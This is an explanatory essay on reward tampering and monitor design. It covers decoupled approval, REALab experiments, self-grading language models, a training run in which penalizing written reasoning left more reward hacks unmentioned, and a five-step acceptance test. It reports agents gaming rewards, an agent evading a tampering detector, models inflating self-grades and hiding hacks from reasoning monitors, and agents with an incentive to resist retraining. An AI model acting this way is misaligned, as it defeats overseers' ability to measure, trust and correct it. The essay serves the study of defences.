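A belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the predictive model that produces it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program built for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior if the agent switched to the second, although nothing in the world had changed.

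The agent could therefore have a reason to influence its own predictive model. If it accounts for later changes to the model when it plans, it may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model, and so to resist further training. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such goal if it plans as though its current model would choose all its later actions. This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

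Even then, the agent can gain by reaching belief states that the reward program misinterprets. If the program treated a belief about pictures on the lens as a belief about diamonds, the agent would again be rewarded for collecting fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues are somewhat reassured that an agent that does not tamper with its predictive model keeps a stable relation between the world and its beliefs, which makes those beliefs interpretable in principle. Interpreting a neural network's beliefs in practice is an unsolved problem. Training must also lead the network to represent the quantity the overseer cares about. If nothing could ever remove the fake diamonds, training a model only to predict the camera image would give it no incentive to retain information about the real diamond.

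Belief-based rewards assume that the reward function stays fixed. Another design, current-reward-function optimization, protects that function from tampering. The agent predicts where each possible plan would lead and scores the predictions with its current reward function. A furnace controller then gains nothing by planning to raise the stored smoke limit tomorrow, because it scores tomorrow's predicted readings with today's limit. It still gains by running the fan, because today's function gives a low penalty to a predicted reading of 2, however much smoke there is. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the design in a gridworld where the agent could push words that stated what earned reward. An ordinary agent changed the rule and collected more reward, while the agent that used the current rule was much better at collecting diamonds,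 as the designers wanted. The design protects the reward function but not the readings it scores, so an overseer would need to combine it with a method such as belief-based rewards.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval needs neither a model of the sensor nor access to the agent's beliefs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval of single actions, as under MONA. Such an agent can still gain by tampering if an action inflates the feedback on itself. One remedy is for the supervisor to judge every action before the agent takes it, but then the agent has to wait at each step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by separating the action the agent takes from the action it asks about. In state s, with policy π, one round of training goes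 as follows:

1. Draw an action a from π, and separately draw a query k from π.
2. Take action a, which moves the world to a new state s′.
3. Collect the supervisor's approval of k, written δ(s, k). Tampering may have added an amount c(s′) to it.
4. Make k more or less likely according to the feedback received, δ(s, k) + c(s′). Leave a out of the update.

The method works because k and a are independent. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the feedback times ∇log π(k|s), the direction that makes k more likely. The average adjustment is therefore

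E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. The tampering term therefore disappears, so on average the agent learns what it would have learned from untampered feedback.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The supervisor rates the first 1 and the second 0, but taking the second adds 10 to the next feedback. With ordinary approval, the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, so the actions receive 1 and 10 and the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent tampers on a share p of steps and chooses which action to ask about independently of the one it takes. Queries about the approved action then receive 1 + 10p on average and queries about the tampering action receive 10p, so the approved action stays ahead by 1 for any p.

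This independence is easy to lose. In a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, the policy changes during training. When it favors tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so those queries tend to coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions the agent seldom asks about. With the correction, the agent preferred the approved action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, the agent did so in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval it did so in none.

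### When tampering favors one answer

The argument assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every query by the same amount. Suppose a low smoke reading puts the overseer in a good mood and adds 3 to every approval that day. The controller gains nothing by running the fan, because the approval of a clean burn rises by 3 as well. But the overseer might instead conclude from the low reading that running the fan is good practice. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandizing, because it raises the feedback on queries about itself.

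If tampering in the two-action example adds 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries receive 10p on average, where p is the fraction of steps on which the agent tampers. The approved action receives 1, so training favors it while the agent tampers on fewer than one step in ten, but favors tampering above that rate. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could be extended to cases where self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof for later work.

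The overseer's job is also harder, because judging a query means predicting the result of an action that the agent may never take. If the controller burned at full that day and the overseer is asked about a clean burn, that day's smoke can't tell them the answer. Although tampering adds nothing to the average update, it makes individual updates noisier, so the agent needs more feedback to learn the same thing.

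### Tests in REALab

Researchers usually give a simulated agent its reward through a channel it can't tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a three-dimensional environment without such a channel. The distance between two blocks represents each feedback value, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts the next reading and all later ones.

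In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value on the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the value the feedback program had written. They trained some agents by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and others by Q-learning.

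| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
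| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with a secure channel gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably the rate at which agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradient matched that rate.

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came with approval of single steps, before any decoupling. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions mostly gathered apples as intended, but when their route passed right next to a block, they picked it up and carried it around. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering, which is the kind MONA can't prevent.

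The detector had caught every tampering episode by a separate, ordinary agent. When Uesato and colleagues used it as a penalty during training, the new agent learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The approval agents faced no such detector, and their supervisor did not try to recognize tampering.

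That supervisor was a neural network trained beforehand on the true reward, which it received through a secure channel. It stood in for a well-informed human, but an overseer with such a channel could use it to train the agent directly. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could judge, and the results average only two runs per agent. The method did work somewhat beyond the conditions of its proof, since Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks do not satisfy the assumption of equal shifts. It also solved all of 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, while ordinary approval solved 35 per cent.

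In another REALab task, the researchers trained the supervisor to disapprove of tampering. Agents given ordinary training tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, but every approval agent tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent, with or without decoupling, so the task doesn't help to distinguish the approval methods from one another.

### Trials on language models

Such designs are needed for language models too. When Çağatan and Zhao trained models on the observed reward in their text gridworlds, the gap between that reward and the hidden score persisted even when they assigned credit more finely to individual actions and used prompts to encourage exploration. Neither change removes the incentive to exploit the observed reward.

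Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's self-assigned grade has no effect on its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer.

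The difference was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. With the self-grade as reward, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average, compared with about 0.55 when training ignored the grades. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic but still inflated its grades.

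Cutting the path therefore removed much of the inflation, but the grades would still mislead an overseer who trusted them. Part of the remaining gap may come from the measure, which counts word overlap with a reference summary and so gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy it. Their experiment relied on a trustworthy outside measure, while decoupled approval and the other designs are meant to work without one.

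Language models pose an extra difficulty for belief-based rewards. In Hibbard's design, the predictive model learns only to predict, so the reward doesn't influence it. But a language model uses the same weights to represent the world and to choose its words, so training it with a reward based on its apparent beliefs can change how it represents those beliefs.

Some recent methods reward or read something close to belief, though not to prevent tampering. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains models that handle images and text to state a belief before they act. In one of its comparison methods, another model checks the stated belief against the true hidden state, which a furnace overseer can't see. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) bases part of the reward on the model's internal attention patterns, because different internal reasoning can produce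 the same text.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) shows that a simple linear readout of a model's internal states can predict the average score its answers will receive from an automatic checker. The readout was often more accurate than a separate network trained to predict that score. But because it predicts the score rather than the quality of the answer, using it as the reward would restore the incentive to steer the score. A belief-based reward for the furnace would have to use the controller's belief about the smoke, not its prediction of the sensor reading.

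### Choosing a design

The designs require the overseer to know different things. Path-specific objectives suit a plant that engineers understand well and can simulate. Decoupled approval suits tasks in which a person can judge a proposed action but the agent can interfere with how that judgment reaches the training program. It also has the strongest test results. Belief-based rewards would help most against exploits nobody has foreseen, but they depend on reading an agent's beliefs more reliably than anyone now can.

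| Design | Main assumptions | Main costs | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | The designer has marked every variable an exploit could use, can estimate its default value, and can tolerate side effects on it | A causal model and usually a simulation | A three-action example and a simulated recommender |
| History-based reward | The record shows whether the agent did the task, and a program can recognize this | Writing a program that can judge a long record | An argument that a suitable reward exists, with a gridworld example |
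| Belief-based reward | The agent's model tracks what the overseer cares about, and the reward program reads it correctly | Interpreting the model and keeping up as it changes | A gridworld example, worked out by reasoning |
| Decoupled approval | The supervisor judges untaken actions accurately, and tampering shifts all feedback equally | A great deal of approval, with noisier updates | Tampering in 6% of REALab episodes, against 18% without decoupling |
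| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and its inputs are secure | An agent that can consult the function when it evaluates plans | A gridworld in which the agent left the reward rule alone |

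## How to check that a remedy changed behaviour

After installing a remedy, an overseer will usually look first at the reading that used to show violations. It will show fewer violations if the agent has started to comply, but also if the agent has become better at steering the reading.

Suppose the furnace controller exceeds the smoke limit on 50 days out of 100, and the sensor flags 40 of those days. The engineers raise the penalty and retrain the controller. Over the next 100 days, the sensor flags only 8 days.

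| What the controller does | Days over the limit | Share of those days the sensor flags | Days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| After: burns more cleanly | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| After: burns as before, and runs the fan more | 50 | 16% | 8 |
| After: burns harder, and runs the fan most of the time | 80 | 10% | 8 |

The overseer sees only the number of flagged days, which is the number of violations multiplied by the share the sensor catches. The engineers may have measured the 80 per cent carefully, but they did so before the controller was trained under the higher penalty. An inspector could distinguish the three cases, which the sensor's complete record can't do, by opening the chimney on 20 randomly chosen days. They would find too much soot about 2 times in the first case, 10 in the second and 16 in the third.

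Remedies that change the agent's objective need the same check, because the real furnace may have a causal path that the engineers' diagram lacks.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitoring programs to search this text for signs of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that ordinary training scores only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things the model would lose reward for showing in its answer, such as an intention to misbehave. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

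This advantage depends on keeping the reasoning out of the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google used it to estimate the effect of such a penalty and published the figures in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage containing the three figures, which measure different things.

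| Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | How often terms related to hacking appeared, relative to the start |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention |
| Up 26% | Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking, relative to the start |

The middle figures are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's answers. If the model had hacked in 10 per cent of its answers at the start, silent hacks would have made up about 1 per cent of the answers. None of the three measurements gives the total number of hacks, but we can work out what different totals would imply. Suppose the model hacked 100 times on a set of tasks at the start of training, and attempts the same number of tasks at the end.

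| Assumption about the end of training | Total shortcuts | Mentioned | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start of training) | 100 | 88.8 | 11.2 |
| Mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% | 54.5 | 34.6 | 19.8 |
| The total did not change | 100 | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| The total rose by 26% | 126 | 80.1 | 45.9 |

The 61 per cent fall is in hacking-related terminology, whereas the features of the solutions rose. Reading it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts would imply that total shortcuts dropped by almost half, which would make the accident a partial success. If the total instead rose as much as those features did, mentioned shortcuts fell by only 10 per cent, and the model mostly just used fewer hacking-related terms. The features are indirect evidence, so the total may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Silent shortcuts increased unless the total fell by more than 69 per cent, and so large a fall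 is hard to reconcile with the rise in those features.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not cover the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. An overseer who counted hacking-related terms in the first run would have recorded a 61 per cent improvement. Detecting a hack that the reasoning does not mention requires evidence from outside the reasoning.

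A monitor's score can be equally uninformative when developers deliberately add it to the reward. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports that training runs with the same near-zero median monitor score ended with hacking rates ranging from 9 to 94 per cent of answers.

### An acceptance test

Diagnosing a suspected case means finding out whether one agent steers its readings. To accept a remedy, an overseer has to compare agents trained with and without it. The comparison has five steps:

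1. Keep an independent check out of training.
2. Measure real outcomes with it before and after the remedy.
3. Repeat the comparison over several training runs.
4. Confirm that the monitor reads in training what it was validated on.
5. Increase the training and see whether the gap between reading and outcome grows.

An overseer should inspect the training program for any route by which the check's result, or the material the check examines, could reach the reward, because developers can create such a route by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic unintentionally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 per cent of episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of this kind at the company.

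A check can stop working even if it isn't used in training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments with language-model monitors and probes of models' internal activations. The post recommends relying on a held-out monitor only with an empirical or theoretical reason to expect it won't degrade during training.

Suppose two monitors each miss one violation in ten, and training against the first leaves only the violations it misses. The second will catch nine-tenths of what remains if its failures are unrelated to the first's, but none if the two miss the same violations, even though nobody trained against it. A measure of the outcome itself, such as a soot filter at the top of a chimney, is safer than a second monitor that examines similar evidence. After training, engineers can also test the filter with a known amount of smoke.

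For the second step, the overseer needs a baseline from before the remedy was in place, which many forget to collect. The agents should face the same tasks under the same conditions both times. The overseer should count honest successes as well as violations, because an agent can avoid violations without doing the task. Heath's agent in Camera Dropbox, for example, never hacked but rarely did the task.

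| Coding agent, 100 tasks | Honest solutions | Passes by cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| After: cheats less and works more | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| After: cheats less and gives up more | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| After: does less of everything | 10 | 5 | 85 |

In this invented example, cheating falls by the same amount in all three outcomes. The second outcome could still be acceptable, because an overseer may prefer an open failure to a false success. In the third, the remedy has mostly disabled the agent.

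Repeated runs matter because training involves chance. Even with the same data and settings, different random numbers can lead an agent to try different actions early on and learn different behaviour. With one of Zhou and Tao's monitors, three runs that differed only in their random numbers ended with hacking in 9, 13 and 93 per cent of answers. A developer who had trained only once could have reported that the monitor worked well or that it failed.

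Ten thousand answers from a single training run would measure that agent's behaviour precisely but reveal almost nothing about how the next run will turn out. If a remedy fails in one run out of three, three runs will all succeed about 30 per cent of the time, and it takes eight runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If it fails in one run out of ten, it takes 29 runs. Few developers can afford to train a large model that often. They can repeat the comparison on smaller models to learn how reliable the remedy is, but they still have to check the model they intend to use.

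The fourth step guards against the engineering mistake of validating a monitor at one position in the text and reading it at another during training. Developers normally validate a monitor on recorded examples before they put it into training. One of Zhou and Tao's monitors, a probe, passed this test by rating a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest answer about 78 per cent of the time. But they had validated it at the end of the model's code, and the training program read it after some further text. There its score was practically zero from the first recorded training step, so it exerted almost no pressure. All three runs ended with hacking in more than 95 per cent of answers.

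The overseer can catch this mistake by passing some known violations through the actual training program before training begins. The monitor's score should rise, and the penalty should appear in the reward. If an agent that starts out cheating learns to stop, the score should also start high and then fall during training. A score that is already at its minimum on the first day can't be the result of anything the agent learned later.

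The fifth step is to check whether the remedy works only for a while. Baker and colleagues found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward helped when optimization was light. With more optimization, models learned to hide their intent and kept hacking. The figures below show what the furnace's overseer might see in such a case.

| Training steps with the remedy | Days flagged | Days over the limit | Share of violations flagged |
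|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 18 | 17% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 35 | 3% |

Engineers who stopped measuring at 2,000 steps would approve the remedy, and they would be right about the controller at that point. But if they trained it for another 6,000 steps, the reading would keep improving while the smoke got worse. The test therefore has to extend well past the amount of training they plan to use. The share of violations flagged is also worth tracking, because the gap between the two counts shrinks when there are fewer violations.

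A remedy that passes all five steps is credible for the tasks and the amount of training tested. If it fails, the overseer may be tempted to add the independent check to the reward, since the check proved to be the better measure. That would give the agent a reason to steer the check as well, and the overseer would need a new check to find out whether the agent had done so.

### Whether to train on the monitor at all

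Some researchers would keep every monitor out of training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, distinguishes the model's output, the method that produces it, and the technique people use to examine that method. He argues that developers should train only on the output, because training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it. Developers would then be unable to see the model's misbehavior where they most need to. Google follows this policy for written reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why.

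A developer who uses a detector only for measurement can still act on its results. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott imagines a list of ideas for training an AI system, nine-tenths of which would produce a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its developers'. Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 systems built from random ideas on the list, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones will pass. A developer who discards every system that fails and tries another idea therefore ends up with an aligned system half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

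Suppose a developer has 100 systems, 10 of them aligned, and trains each one until it passes the test. If training makes the misaligned systems pass without changing their aims, all 100 pass, and passing gives no evidence that a system is aligned. Discarding systems that fail also selects for passing, but only among systems that weren't shaped to pass, whereas training makes many small adjustments to each system in whatever direction improves its score. This difference shrinks if developers keep revising the same idea after each failed test, because they are then slowly fitting the system to the test by hand.

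*When should we train against a scheming monitor* takes the opposing side. It considers monitors for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Once a monitor has found such behavior, the post argues, leaving it in the model teaches the developers little more and may be unsafe. Training against the behavior could remove the underlying motive, or could favor a model that is harder to detect. The post proposes training when the expected benefit of removing the motive exceeds the risk of making detection harder, though developers can seldom quantify either.

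*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that training on a monitor partly optimizes for hidden misbehavior, which it calls very dangerous, but argues that such training may be safe if the monitors are strong enough and different enough from one another. On this view, developers should use some monitors for training and reserve others for evaluation. They can also make more targeted fixes. If a monitor finds coding agents editing their tests, for example, developers can restore the original tests before scoring instead of penalizing the agents for a high monitor score.

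Experiments support parts of both positions. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* tested the use of a lie detector in training. With GRPO, in which a model learns by comparing its own fresh answers, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in over 85 per cent of cases. Models trained this way became honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training penalized them strongly enough for drifting from their original behaviour. With DPO, in which a model learns from a fixed set of compared answers, deception stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. A model that learns from a fixed set has fewer chances to find new behaviour that the detector misses.

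These results fit the trade-off in the furnace example. A more accurate detector reduces what an agent gains by steering, and a penalty for drifting makes steering harder to reach. Using a monitor in training can therefore help under some conditions, so Mowshowitz's rule is stricter than the evidence requires. The rule is still a sensible default because developers usually can't tell in advance whether their detector is accurate enough, and they can't learn this afterwards from the detector's own score.

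Written reasoning most needs protection from training pressure, because a model can stop mentioning a shortcut and lose almost no reward, whereas giving up the shortcut may lose it the whole reward for the task. An overseer with several monitors could train on one that examines actions and reserve the reasoning and the hidden outcome tests for evaluation. But training on actions could still affect the reserved monitors, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict when it will.
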